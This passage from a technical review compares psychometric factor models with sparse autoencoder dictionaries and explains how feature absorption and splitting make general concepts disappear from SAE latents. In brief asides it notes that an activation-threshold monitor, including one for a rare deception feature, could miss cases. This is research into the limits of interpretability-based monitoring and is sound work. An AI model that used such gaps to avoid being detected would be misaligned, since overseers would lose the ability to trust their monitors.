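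When the constraint held, the higher-order model gave less biased estimates and fewer false positives than the bifactor model, but missed more real effects. When the constraint failed, the bifactor model was usually less biased and detected more real effects, with slightly more false positives. The bifactor model's bias was below 10% of the true effect in 85% of the conditions. Its advantage was consistent in samples of 1,000 but not in samples of 200, especially when the general factor was weak. Wen and colleagues recommend at least 500 people for either model.

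The higher-order model passed the conventional thresholds for good fit even when it was wrong, so a researcher who fitted only that model would have had no warning. RMSEA and TLI were better for the bifactor model even when the constraint held, which counts against the claim that they allow a fair comparison. Two information criteria, AIC and an adjusted version of BIC, favored the right model in both cases. But these data had none of the complications that biased the indices in Greene and colleagues' simulation.

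Wen and colleagues checked 33 papers in one psychology journal that reported bifactor loadings, and none satisfied the proportionality constraint. This probably overstates how often the constraint fails, because sampling error would make the estimated ratios unequal even if the true ones were equal. Still, the result gives little reason to assume proportionality. The assumption matters most for the specific factors. According to *Issues in Estimating Interpretable Lower Order Factors in Second-Order Hierarchical Models*, the part of a narrow factor left after removing the general factor matches the bifactor model's specific factor only to the extent that the loadings are proportional. In real data that violated proportionality, the two sometimes related differently to outside variables.

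### When the groups are unknown

In the cases so far, the researcher knew which items belong together. Nobody would know this for a network's activations, so the analysis would have to find the groups as well as the loadings.

Exploratory factor analysis does this in two stages. It first extracts a set of factors that reproduce the correlations, and then rotates them, which changes the loadings but leaves the predicted correlations the same. Fit cannot help to choose a rotation, so the choice depends on a criterion of simplicity. Jennrich and Bentler introduced criteria for bifactor models in 2011. Their "bi-quartimin" rotation minimises a quantity of the form

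$$Q = \sum_i \sum_{k<l} s_{ik}^2\, s_{il}^2$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the loading of item $i$ on group factor $k$. $Q$ is zero when every item loads on at most one group factor, which is the pattern a bifactor model requires. The general loadings do not appear in $Q$, so an item can have any general loading at no cost.

$Q$ also falls when group loadings shrink, so the rotation can reach a low $Q$ by moving a whole group factor's variance into the general factor. The general factor then looks stronger than it is, and the group factor nearly vanishes. Mansolf and Reise (2016), in *Exploratory Bifactor Analysis*, call this factor collapse.

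Mansolf and Reise compared the Jennrich-Bentler rotations with the Schmid-Leiman transformation on invented tests with one general factor and four group factors. They gave each method the exact correlations, so sampling error could not explain any mistake. They also ran the rotations from 1,000 random starting points, because the algorithm may stop at a local minimum short of the best solution. Jennrich and Bentler's second criterion, bi-geomin, allows items to load on more than one group factor.

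| True loadings | Schmid-Leiman | Bi-quartimin | Bi-geomin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Correct | Wrong | Same problem expected |
| Not proportional, one group per item | Close, but not exact | Correct from every start | 28 solutions, the best one correct |
| Some items in two groups | General loadings too high for those items | Collapsed from every start | 47 solutions, the best one almost correct |

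The loadings in the first row are proportional, which means the column of general loadings is a weighted sum of the four group columns, so the correlations contain only four factors' worth of information. The Schmid-Leiman transformation starts by extracting four factors and works perfectly. The Jennrich-Bentler method extracts five. The extra factor loaded almost entirely on one item, and the model appeared to explain 99.5% of that item's variance. Mansolf and Reise expect similar trouble when the loadings are only nearly proportional.

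In the last row, only 137 of the 1,000 starts reached a nearly perfect solution, while 247 reached the next best solution, which had collapsed. A single run of the rotation would have been almost twice as likely to produce the collapsed solution as the nearly perfect one. Mansolf and Reise recommend using at least 1,000 starts and examining the ten best solutions. They also advise treating Schmid-Leiman loadings as a description of the data rather than an estimate of the true structure, although the errors in their examples were fairly small.

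Later methods try to fix these faults. *Iteration of Partially Specified Target Matrices* starts from a Schmid-Leiman solution and repeatedly rotates towards an updated target pattern, which accurately recovered the bifactor structures in its simulation. In *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025) fit the correlations directly, without rotation. They require $s_{ik}s_{il} = 0$ for every item and every pair of group factors, so each item belongs to at most one group and researchers don't have to decide whether a loading of 0.15 counts as zero. The search can still stop at a poor solution, so they used 50 random starts in simulations and 200 on real data.

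### Learning a deeper hierarchy

Qiao and colleagues also published an exploratory method for hierarchies of any depth in 2025, which builds on this one. Even a small test has far too many possible hierarchies to compare, so the method works down from the general factor, solving one small problem at a time.

Qiao and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 items. It starts with a general factor on all the items and tries giving this factor no children, two children, three, and so on up to a preset limit. For each number, it looks for the division of the items that best fits the correlations. At this stage, each group has several spare factors that stand in for any descendants whose structure is still unknown. The method then tries smaller numbers of spare factors and scores each version by its misfit plus a penalty for extra loadings, much as BIC does. It keeps the number of children with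 the best score.

If the method succeeds, the first round finds three children, on items 1–8, 9–12 and 13–16. The method then examines each child the same way, keeping its estimates for the general factor fixed. It finds that items 1–8 divide into 1–4 and 5–8, finds no further divisions and stops. A last step re-estimates all the loadings together. The result is six factors in three layers.

The proof that this method finds the true hierarchy assumes a large sample, data produced by a hierarchy of the required form, and an exact search for the best division of the items. An exact search is infeasible for a long test, so the software uses an approximate one.

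On an Agreeableness scale from a personality test, the method returned ten factors in four layers. Nobody knows the true structure of agreeableness, so this result can't confirm that the method works, but it shows that two layers of factors may be too few. The illustration above had 16 items, while even a small language model can have hundreds of neurons in a layer. We don't yet know whether the method would work on activations.

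### Whether a general factor is a cause

Even if a researcher has the right loadings and a strong general factor, that factor may not correspond to anything in the mind. Thomson's many small units can produce a general factor without a general ability, and so can network models. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary.

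A network of abilities that support one another can produce the same correlations as a common cause. If four abilities support one another equally, so that any two correlate at 0.25 when the other two are held fixed, the ordinary correlation between any two is 0.50. A single general factor with a loading of 0.71 on every ability reproduces these correlations perfectly, so no fit index could reveal that they came from a network with no general factor.

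Defenders of general ability reply that it does not depend on the choice of tests. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave the same people three batteries of ability tests and found that the general factors from each correlated almost perfectly. This is good evidence against the view that each battery creates its own general factor, but weaker evidence for a single cause, because three broad batteries would also draw on much the same collection of Thomson's units, or on the same network.

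The p factor does less well on this test. Bonifay and colleagues note that its loadings vary markedly between studies, and that the specific factors beside it are often unreliable or have zero or negative loadings. A flexible model can fit well each time even when its general factor changes meaning between studies, yet researchers had counted repeated good fit as successful replication.

A general factor can be useful without being a cause. A total score may predict exam results whether it reflects one ability or a network of many, and Greene and colleagues recommend judging models partly by how well they serve a study's purpose. This supports using general factors for prediction or detection, but it doesn't justify expecting that changing the general factor would change everything that loads on it.

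Interventions could distinguish these explanations even though correlations cannot. If abilities form a network, training one should improve the others. If they only share a common cause, training one should not affect the others, but changing the cause should affect them all.

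## Why sparse dictionaries lose general concepts: theory and simulation

A general factor may be only a summary of correlations. But even if a network has a feature for a general concept, with its own direction in the activations, an SAE trained on those activations may lack a latent that fires whenever the concept is present. This is because the training loss can be lower when the general latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain the concept.

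### What absorption saves

Suppose a parent feature, "dog", is present in 25% of inputs and its child, "labrador", in 5%. Their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The activation is $w_1 + w_2$ for a labrador, $w_1$ for any other dog, and zero when there is no dog.

A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both latents fire on a labrador. An absorbing dictionary keeps the dog latent's direction but changes the labrador latent's direction to $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, their sum scaled to length 1. On a labrador, only this second latent fires, with value $\sqrt{2}$, which reconstructs $w_1 + w_2$ exactly.

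| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful: active latents | Faithful: L1 | Absorbing: active latents | Absorbing: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other dog | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| No dog | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them, just as fit cannot determine the rotation in factor analysis. The choice therefore depends on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the absorbing dictionary whether it counts active latents or adds up their values.

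The saving depends on nesting. If the two features were independent, the second would occur without the first in 3.75% of inputs. In those inputs, the absorbing latent would add a dog direction when no dog was present, and the dog latent could not cancel it because latents are never negative.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily on the way from one dictionary to the other. They describe a family of dictionaries by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The labrador latent's direction is $w_2 + \delta w_1$, and the dog latent's encoder subtracts $\delta$ times the labrador feature. On a labrador the dog latent fires at $1 - \delta$, and the labrador latent supplies the missing $\delta$. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, and the average L1 cost is

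$$0.20 + 0.05\,(2 - \delta)$$

which falls from 0.30 to 0.25. It ends at 0.25 instead of 0.27 because the proof lets the labrador direction grow longer than 1. If the direction has to keep length 1, the cost still falls all the way, to 0.27. The number of active latents, by contrast, stays the same until $\delta$ reaches 1 and the dog latent goes silent. Under L1, every small step towards absorption pays.

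The proof assumes perpendicular features of fixed strength, exact nesting and an SAE without biases. It compares only dictionaries within this family, so it doesn't show that training will end at full absorption or that no dictionary outside the family does better.

### A simulation with four features

Chanin and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features, whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always with strength 1. The SAE had four latents, enough for one per feature. They trained it on 100 million inputs with an L1 penalty.

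When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then let the second feature (the child) occur only when the first (the parent) did, keeping the child's overall frequency at 5% of inputs. The first latent kept the parent's direction but stopped firing when the child was present. The second latent fired on the child and added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The other two features were unaffected. Since only this dependence had changed, the experiment is good evidence that nesting causes absorption in this setting.

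Real features probably vary in strength, and full absorption then has a cost, because a single latent cannot adjust the parent and the child separately. When the parent's strength varied with a variance of 0.1, the SAE compromised:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
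| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values are consistent with the child latent supplying about 0.78 of the parent direction and the parent latent adding the rest. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The parent latent adds 0.22 at a parent strength of 1.00 and 0.12 at 0.90. At 0.75, the child latent supplies slightly too much, so the parent latent is inactive. A monitor that flags any parent latent activation above zero would catch the labradors at 1.00 and 0.90 but miss the one at 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss them all.

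In another run, where the nesting was inexact and the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the SAE still learned a weaker version of the same pattern.

### Why a nested pair is unstable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks more generally which sets of latents could be optimal, whatever process produced the data. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty and ideal codes, meaning that each latent can take any nonnegative value on each input, without the limits of an encoder. It then rules out any dictionary whose loss a small change would lower.

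For a nested pair, such a change is easy to find. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values of a dog latent and a labrador latent, and $\theta$ the angle between their directions. Lower the dog latent by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the labrador latent's value, and tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction to compensate:

$$(z_1 - \epsilon z_2)\,w_1 + z_2\,(w_2 + \epsilon w_1) = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2$$

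The reconstruction is the same. The dog latent's average value drops by $\epsilon$ times the average of $z_2$. The labrador direction becomes longer by about $\epsilon\cos\theta$, and scaling it back to length 1 raises the labrador latent's values in proportion. L1 therefore changes by about $-\epsilon(1-\cos\theta)$ times the average of $z_2$, a decrease unless the two directions coincide. The change is possible because the dog latent is positive whenever the labrador latent is, so its value can always be reduced.

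Dorrell's general condition covers any number of latents. For a chosen latent, each input on which it is off gives a vector of the other latents' values, with each value divided by that latent's average over the whole data set. Another vector has an entry $1 - \cos\theta$ for each of the other latents, where $\theta$ is the angle between that latent's direction and the chosen latent's. In an optimal dictionary, this angle vector must be a weighted average of the value vectors, which means it lies in their convex hull. Roughly, the other latents must still cover enough of their range while the chosen latent is off.

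With two latents that are sometimes off together, this reduces to

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{largest value of latent 2 while latent 1 is off}}{\text{average value of latent 2}}$$

The left side is never more than 2. For two independent features of strength 1, where the second is present in 5% of inputs, the right side is 1/0.05, or 20, so the condition holds whatever the angle between their directions. For a nested pair, the right side is zero because no labrador appears while the dog latent is off, so the condition holds only if the directions are identical. Strongly correlated features such as "hospital" and "nurse" can occur together most of the time without comparable harm, provided that each sometimes occurs strongly without the other.

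Splitting and absorption both prevent latents from firing together. Splitting leaves one latent for each breed, while absorption leaves one for labradors and one for all other dogs. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". If five breeds, each present in 5% of inputs, made up all the dogs in the worked example, absorbing every breed would result in splitting. This would cut the average number of active latents from 0.50 to 0.25 and L1 from 0.50 to about 0.35. The general latent would never fire, and the SAE could use it for something unrelated.

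An optimal dictionary that has a latent for the parent concept (dog) but none for the child (labrador) must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This follows from a second condition, on what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### What happens as the dictionary grows

Under an L1 penalty, more latents make the problem worse. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing straight at it would reconstruct it with a smaller penalty, as with the labrador. With unlimited latents, one optimal solution would give every data point its own latent. Dorrell shows that data points in the same direction from the decoder's bias can still share a latent, and that points very close to the bias need none. But in this limit, no general concept keeps a latent that fires alongside more specific ones.

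Actual dictionaries are far from this limit because they have many fewer latents than training inputs. The limit shows which way the objective pushes, and it gives no reason to expect a wider dictionary trained with the same penalty to restore lost parent concepts.

### The check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the pair condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the 65,024 test tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still with no violations.

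These tokens came from the same collection of web text as the SAE's training data. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. In French and German, the parents were latents that respond to foreign words such as "résumé" in English text. On a page of French, they fired so widely that latents for ordinary grammar never fired without them. In English, one of those grammar latents had fired 2,129 times, 2,115 of them without its parent. In Python code, a latent for islands and beaches became the child of a latent for stray spaces.

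The result fits the theory, and the test can fail, as it does on other kinds of text. But the test is easy to pass, since a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough. The result shows that frequent latents in this SAE are never strictly nested, but not that they had absorbed any particular concept. The French example shows that a latent's relation to the others can change on unfamiliar text, and Dorrell suggests checking the condition to detect when an SAE no longer suits its data, since the check takes little compute.

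Real encoders are also more limited than Dorrell's ideal codes. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a boundary can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex regions around the two sets of examples do not touch. In the dog example, one boundary isolates all dogs, so a complete dog latent is possible. Another separates dogs other than labradors from everything else, so full absorption is possible too. If the labradors' activations were surrounded by those of other dogs, however, no single latent could fire on all the other dogs and stay silent on the labradors, so absorption would be incomplete. These results concern which latents could exist, and training may find different ones.

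### A theory in which parents return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ fixed features, which they call "atoms". Their SAEs keep the $K$ largest latents on each input instead of using an L1 penalty. They prove that a dictionary of limited size with near-optimal reconstruction recovers the most common atoms first.

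For nested features, the theorem considers families of one parent and two children. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers the whole family $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m/3)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the family occurs, $T(m/3)$ is the combined frequency of all the families beyond the $m/3$ most common (rounding down), and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary's size. Recovery here means that some latent fires on almost the same inputs as the parent, and that two others do the same for the children. As the dictionary grows, $T$ shrinks and rarer families qualify.

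Peng and colleagues explain how a general concept can be lost, using a pet feature whose children are dog and cat. With one latent, the SAE learns a general pet direction with a little of each child mixed in, much as Dorrell's condition on left-out features requires. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, it can represent pet, dog and cat separately. So a parent should appear in a small dictionary, disappear in a medium one and reappear in a large one.

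They tested this on two embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into a single vector, using about 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one, which is hard to reconcile with the view that features keep splitting. On three labelled hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), average recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. The clearest case of a returning parent is the latent for words beginning with "a". The table shows the share of words with each two-letter prefix that activated it.

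| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, whose direction included part of the "a" direction. As absorption predicts, the general latent stopped firing on most words with those prefixes but still fired on all the "ah" words, for which Peng and colleagues list no separate latent at that size. At 131,072 latents, all four prefixes had their own latents, and the general latent fired on nearly all the words again.

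The experiment changed the cap on active latents along with dictionary size, using 32 for the two smaller dictionaries and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave small dictionaries the looser cap, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that too tight a cap may be the main cause of splitting. This weakens the evidence that increasing dictionary size restores parents, but it supports their broader claim that parents and children can coexist in one dictionary.

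Their main score, F1, combines precision and recall, so it can also be high for a latent that misses a whole subcategory. In the worked example, a dog latent that no longer fires on any labrador still has perfect precision and a recall of 0.80, for an F1 of 0.89. The breakdown by prefix is much more informative than the averages.

The guarantee is weak for rare concepts. If the frequency of the $n$th most common atom falls as $1/n^2$, the corresponding theorem for features without nesting guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size, which is about 362 for 131,072 latents. Simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, but they still recovered common features first. A feature for deception, if it were rare in the training text, could come after many more common features.

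### Where the two theories differ

Dorrell's mathematical claims about optimal dictionaries don't contradict those of Peng and colleagues, because the objectives differ. L1 penalizes all activity, so removing the dog latent's response to labradors always lowers the penalty. A cap on the number of active latents has no effect until a dictionary reaches it, so an SAE gains nothing by using one latent where two would do if the cap is at least as large as the number of features present. Absorption helps when the cap is lower, because it lets the SAE represent another feature.

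The second difference is in how strongly features fire. Chanin and colleagues' proof fixes every strength at 1, while Peng and colleagues let parent and child strengths vary freely, so the child may be stronger than the parent. Suppose a labrador latent includes half of the dog direction. On an input with dog strength 0.3 and labrador strength 0.9, it adds 0.45 of the dog direction, more than the 0.3 present, and the dog latent can't subtract the excess. Without a penalty, absorption causes such errors and has no offsetting benefit.

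With an L1 penalty, a small amount of absorption still lowers the loss. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reduction in the penalty is proportional to $\delta$, while the squared error grows only as $\delta^3$. At $\delta = 0.2$, the dog latent would be inactive on 10% of labradors. The best value of $\delta$ approaches zero as the penalty does. Dorrell's condition implies that the dog latent has gaps but doesn't determine how large they are, and a latent with small gaps would still count as recovered under Peng and colleagues' definition.

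Some of the other assumptions behind the recovery theorem may not hold in a real network:

- Every active family has exactly one active child. A text can mention a dog without a breed, and a single lie can both forge a record and hide a mistake.
- The cap equals the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model.
- No two directions in the dictionary are nearly the same. This rules out anything like Dorrell's limit of one latent per data point.

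The measurements seem to conflict more than the theorems do. Dorrell found no strictly nested pairs among the frequent latents of the GPT-2 SAE, while Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from their largest dictionary for one of the embedding models. Different objectives could explain this, since the first SAE had an L1 penalty and the second had a cap, but the criteria also differ. A single exception rules out strict nesting, whereas Peng and colleagues looked for correlations between latents, which can hold despite exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in capped SAEs on a language model, in the first-letter study discussed later, so a cap alone does not prevent it.

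An experiment could separate the explanations by varying dictionary size and the cap independently on the same activations, and measuring how often the parent latent fires on each child's cases. If gaps in the parent's firing closed as the dictionary grew under a fixed, generous cap, that would support the prediction that lost parents return. If they closed only when the cap loosened, size would matter much less than sparsity. If they remained under every setting, that would suggest that the network's features don't have the assumed form. Peng and colleagues have so far used only embeddings, and they name the activations inside language models as a natural next test. Researchers could also use probes for both concepts to measure whether parent and child strengths vary independently.

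### Planted nesting with 256 features

Both theories describe dictionaries that are optimal or close to it, but training may not reach them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does on a harder version of the four-feature simulation. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, so their directions overlapped, and about eight features were present at once when none were nested. The experiment varied the L1 penalty, the number of latents, and the share of the 128 feature pairs in which one feature could occur only with the other. The design comes from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda, which proves that with only two nested features the best dictionary has one latent on the parent and one on the sum of parent and child. This is the absorbing dictionary of the worked example, and the agenda calls the second latent a merge.

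Plascencia expected either full recovery of the true features or merges. Full recovery meant that each true direction had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Neither outcome occurred in 200 training runs that followed the specified procedure and covered 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings. In those 10 combinations, on average at most 3.6% of the features had such a latent. Another 3,300 runs covered all 165 combinations with a faster and more common training method, and gave the same result.

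The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used far too many latents. With no nesting and the strongest penalty, about 123 of 256 latents were active on an average input, counting even tiny values, compared with the eight features present. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time at one setting made no real difference. In the only comparison under the specified procedure, doubling the number of latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

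The amount of nesting made little difference, but this is weak evidence that nesting is harmless, because absorption can't occur in an SAE that hasn't found the parent's direction. The design also made nested children much rarer (1 in 1,024 inputs instead of 1 in 32), so any effect of nesting was confounded with rarity. Chanin and colleagues avoided this by keeping the child's frequency fixed.

The result does show that low reconstruction error is poor evidence of recovery when too many latents are active. Peng and colleagues' theorem applies only when the error is low and the cap on active latents is correct. These SAEs had no cap, so it doesn't apply to them. The same generator could test the theorem directly, with a cap near eight, several dictionary sizes, and child concepts that are equally common whether or not they are nested. The 3,300 faster runs took only 29.5 hours of GPU time.

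## Judging a sparse dictionary with factor-model measures

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error without keeping a general concept, so researchers need another test. Psychometricians have a similar problem with exams, and they use omega hierarchical and ECV to measure how much of the variance in scores is due to a general factor. To apply these measures to an SAE, a researcher must first decide what in it corresponds to a general factor. Neither field seems to have worked this out, so the correspondence below is an interpretation.

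### Dictionaries as factor models

Suppose a network has a feature for dogs and one for each breed. In a faithful dictionary, the dog latent fires on every dog, and the latent for that dog's breed also fires. The activation for a labrador is the sum of a general part and a specific part. A bifactor model describes the score on a verbal test item in the same way.

A higher-order model corresponds to two dictionaries, with the second trained on the decoder directions of the first. If the labrador, poodle and beagle latents all include the dog direction, the second dictionary can learn that direction as a separate latent. "Dog" then affects the activation only through the breeds, just as general ability affects test items only through narrower abilities. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) similarly trains an SAE with very few latents on a set of steering vectors, which are directions that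 researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. It interprets the SAE's decoder directions but does not look for a general factor.

After complete splitting, only the breed latents remain, with no general dog latent. Thurstone's theory had no general factor either, but the correlations between the narrow abilities still suggested one. The firing of breed latents doesn't suggest a general dog latent, because each dog has only one breed and so the latents don't fire together.

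Absorption has no counterpart in either factor model. After absorption, the dog latent is active only for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. In both factor models, general ability still contributes to scores on questions that also test verbal skill.

### Where the comparison strains

Each observation in an ability test is a pupil, but an SAE learns from tokens, and tokens from the same text are not independent. Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, study the same problem with pupils grouped in schools. They simulated data with one factor for differences between groups and several for differences between individuals. When they ignored the grouping, a bifactor model fitted well, usually with inflated general loadings. In a collection of texts, a "general deception factor" could be only the difference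 between novels and instruction manuals. Researchers can avoid this by using one observation per text, or by modelling differences within and between texts separately.

An SAE also has far more hidden variables than factor analysis could estimate. The activations of GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so their covariance matrix contains 295,296 distinct numbers. An SAE with 24,576 latents has almost 19 million decoder weights, too many for the covariances alone to determine.

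Unlike factor scores, SAE latents are never negative, so an SAE may need two latents for one continuous trait, one for each end. Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data*, describe a similar error in questionnaire research. They generated answers from a single uniform population, with no real groups in it, and searched for groups of similar people. When they compared people item by item, the algorithm split the simulated people into the high and low halves of the main trait.

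The most serious difference is that a bifactor model requires uncorrelated factors, while a child concept implies its parent. The model can still describe dogs if it replaces "labrador" with the part of it that "dog" does not predict. If a fifth of dogs are labradors, this part equals 0.8 for a labrador, −0.2 for any other dog and 0 when there is no dog. It is uncorrelated with "dog", but SAE latents cannot be negative. These parts also correlate negatively between breeds, which the standard bifactor model forbids. The assumption of uncorrelated factors is doubtful even for human abilities, which are probably correlated according to *AI Cartography* (2026), a paper that specifies a bifactor model for the benchmark scores of AI systems.

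### When sparsity determines the rotation

Fit alone cannot determine how to rotate the factors. Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the shape of the data often can, but not if the factors have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A scatter plot of two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. When the factors are sparse, most points lie near the origin and the rest form streaks along the axes, so a wrong rotation visibly moves the streaks off the axes. Thurstone checked for these streaks by eye.

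Varimax, a rotation method that Henry Kaiser published in 1958, does the same job automatically. Applied to factor scores $z_{i\ell}$, with $i$ numbering the $n$ observations and $\ell$ the factors, it chooses the rotation that maximises

$$v = \sum_{\ell}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i\ell}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i\ell}^2\Big)^2\right]$$

This quantity is large when each factor has a few extreme scores and many small ones. Rohe and Zeng state the condition for varimax to succeed in terms of kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by its squared variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. If the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, varimax recovers them from unlimited data, apart from their order and signs. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has a kurtosis above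 3. Sparsity can therefore determine the rotation of the factors when correlations cannot, and this result is some of the best theoretical support for the idea behind SAEs.

But the support is weakest for general concepts. A feature that is present with probability $p$, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

For rare features, this exceeds 3 only when $p$ is below about 21%. In the earlier example, labradors appear in 5% of inputs and have a kurtosis of 18.05. Dogs appear in 25% and have a kurtosis of 2.33, which is below the threshold. An absorbed dog latent, which fires on the 20% of inputs that contain other dogs, has a kurtosis of 3.25, just above it. But a value so close to 3 is of limited use, because the sample size that guarantees recovery grows at least as fast as $1/(\kappa-3)^2$ as the kurtosis $\kappa$ approaches 3, according to *Discussion of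 "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022).

Nesting also violates the assumption of independence. With these frequencies and unlimited data, varimax would return two factors, one of which is almost exactly "labrador". The other should be "dog", but labradors score −0.07 standard deviations from the mean on it, which is closer to the score for inputs without a dog (−0.53) than to the score for other dogs (1.99).

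This looks much like absorption, but it arises without an SAE or an L1 penalty. Varimax keeps its factors uncorrelated, so it cannot return both "dog" and "labrador", which are correlated. Loosening the penalty on an SAE may therefore help but leave part of the problem unsolved for other methods.

Oblique rotations allow correlated factors, but they also have trouble with general factors. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (Liu, Wallin and colleagues, 2022) studies rotations that minimise the sum of $|\lambda|^p$ over all loadings $\lambda$. With $p = 1$, an L1 penalty on loadings, the method provably finds the true loadings if each item loads on only one factor, but in a bifactor model every item loads on two. Liu and colleagues give an example with seven items, three of which load on both factors, where $p = 1$ returns the wrong loadings and $p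 = 0.5$ returns the right ones. They still recommend starting with $p = 1$ because it is easier to compute and the results are usually similar.

Real activations seem to have the non-Gaussian structure that these methods need. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for the least Gaussian directions, to a million activations from each of three language models. The decoder directions of public SAEs were much less Gaussian than random directions, although nobody had trained the SAEs for this. ICA's directions were even less Gaussian, and a few of them could detect concepts about as well as a few SAE latents. But classical ICA assumes that the sources are independent and that there are no more of them than the activation has entries, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Parent and child concepts are not independent, and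 in superposition there are more sources than entries.

### A correlation that changes sign

The dog example also shows how a standard factor analysis of an SAE could go wrong. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a network. They are calculated from the same frequencies and two dictionaries as before.

| Measure | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
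| Correlation between the firing of the two latents | +0.40 | −0.11 |
| Cosine between their decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Share of dogs on which the dog latent fires (recall) | 100% | 80% |
| Squared correlation of the dog latent with the presence of a dog | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If two latents fire on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of inputs, and fire together on a share $p_{12}$, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

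In the faithful dictionary, the dog and labrador latents fire together on all labradors, so the numerator is 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0375, and $r$ is 0.40. In the absorbing dictionary, the dog latent fires on 20% of inputs and never together with the labrador latent, so the numerator is 0 − 0.20 × 0.05 = −0.01, and $r$ is −0.11.

The perfectly nested pair has a correlation of only 0.40 because that is the highest possible value for two yes/no variables with these frequencies. Ordinary correlations between yes/no variables depend partly on how common each variable is, and this can create spurious factors. *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables* gives the example of a logic test with 35 right-or-wrong questions that should measure one ability. A method based on ordinary correlations suggested three factors, while two methods based on polychoric correlations, which correct for this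 problem, suggested one. The correction would not help here, because it would move the correlation to +1 in the faithful dictionary and −1 in the absorbing one, the largest possible reversal.

Factor analysis of latent firing can miss a general factor that the activations still contain. The dog direction is present in every dog's activation, whichever dictionary one uses, but a psychometrician who knew only the −0.11 would conclude that the two latents share no general trait.

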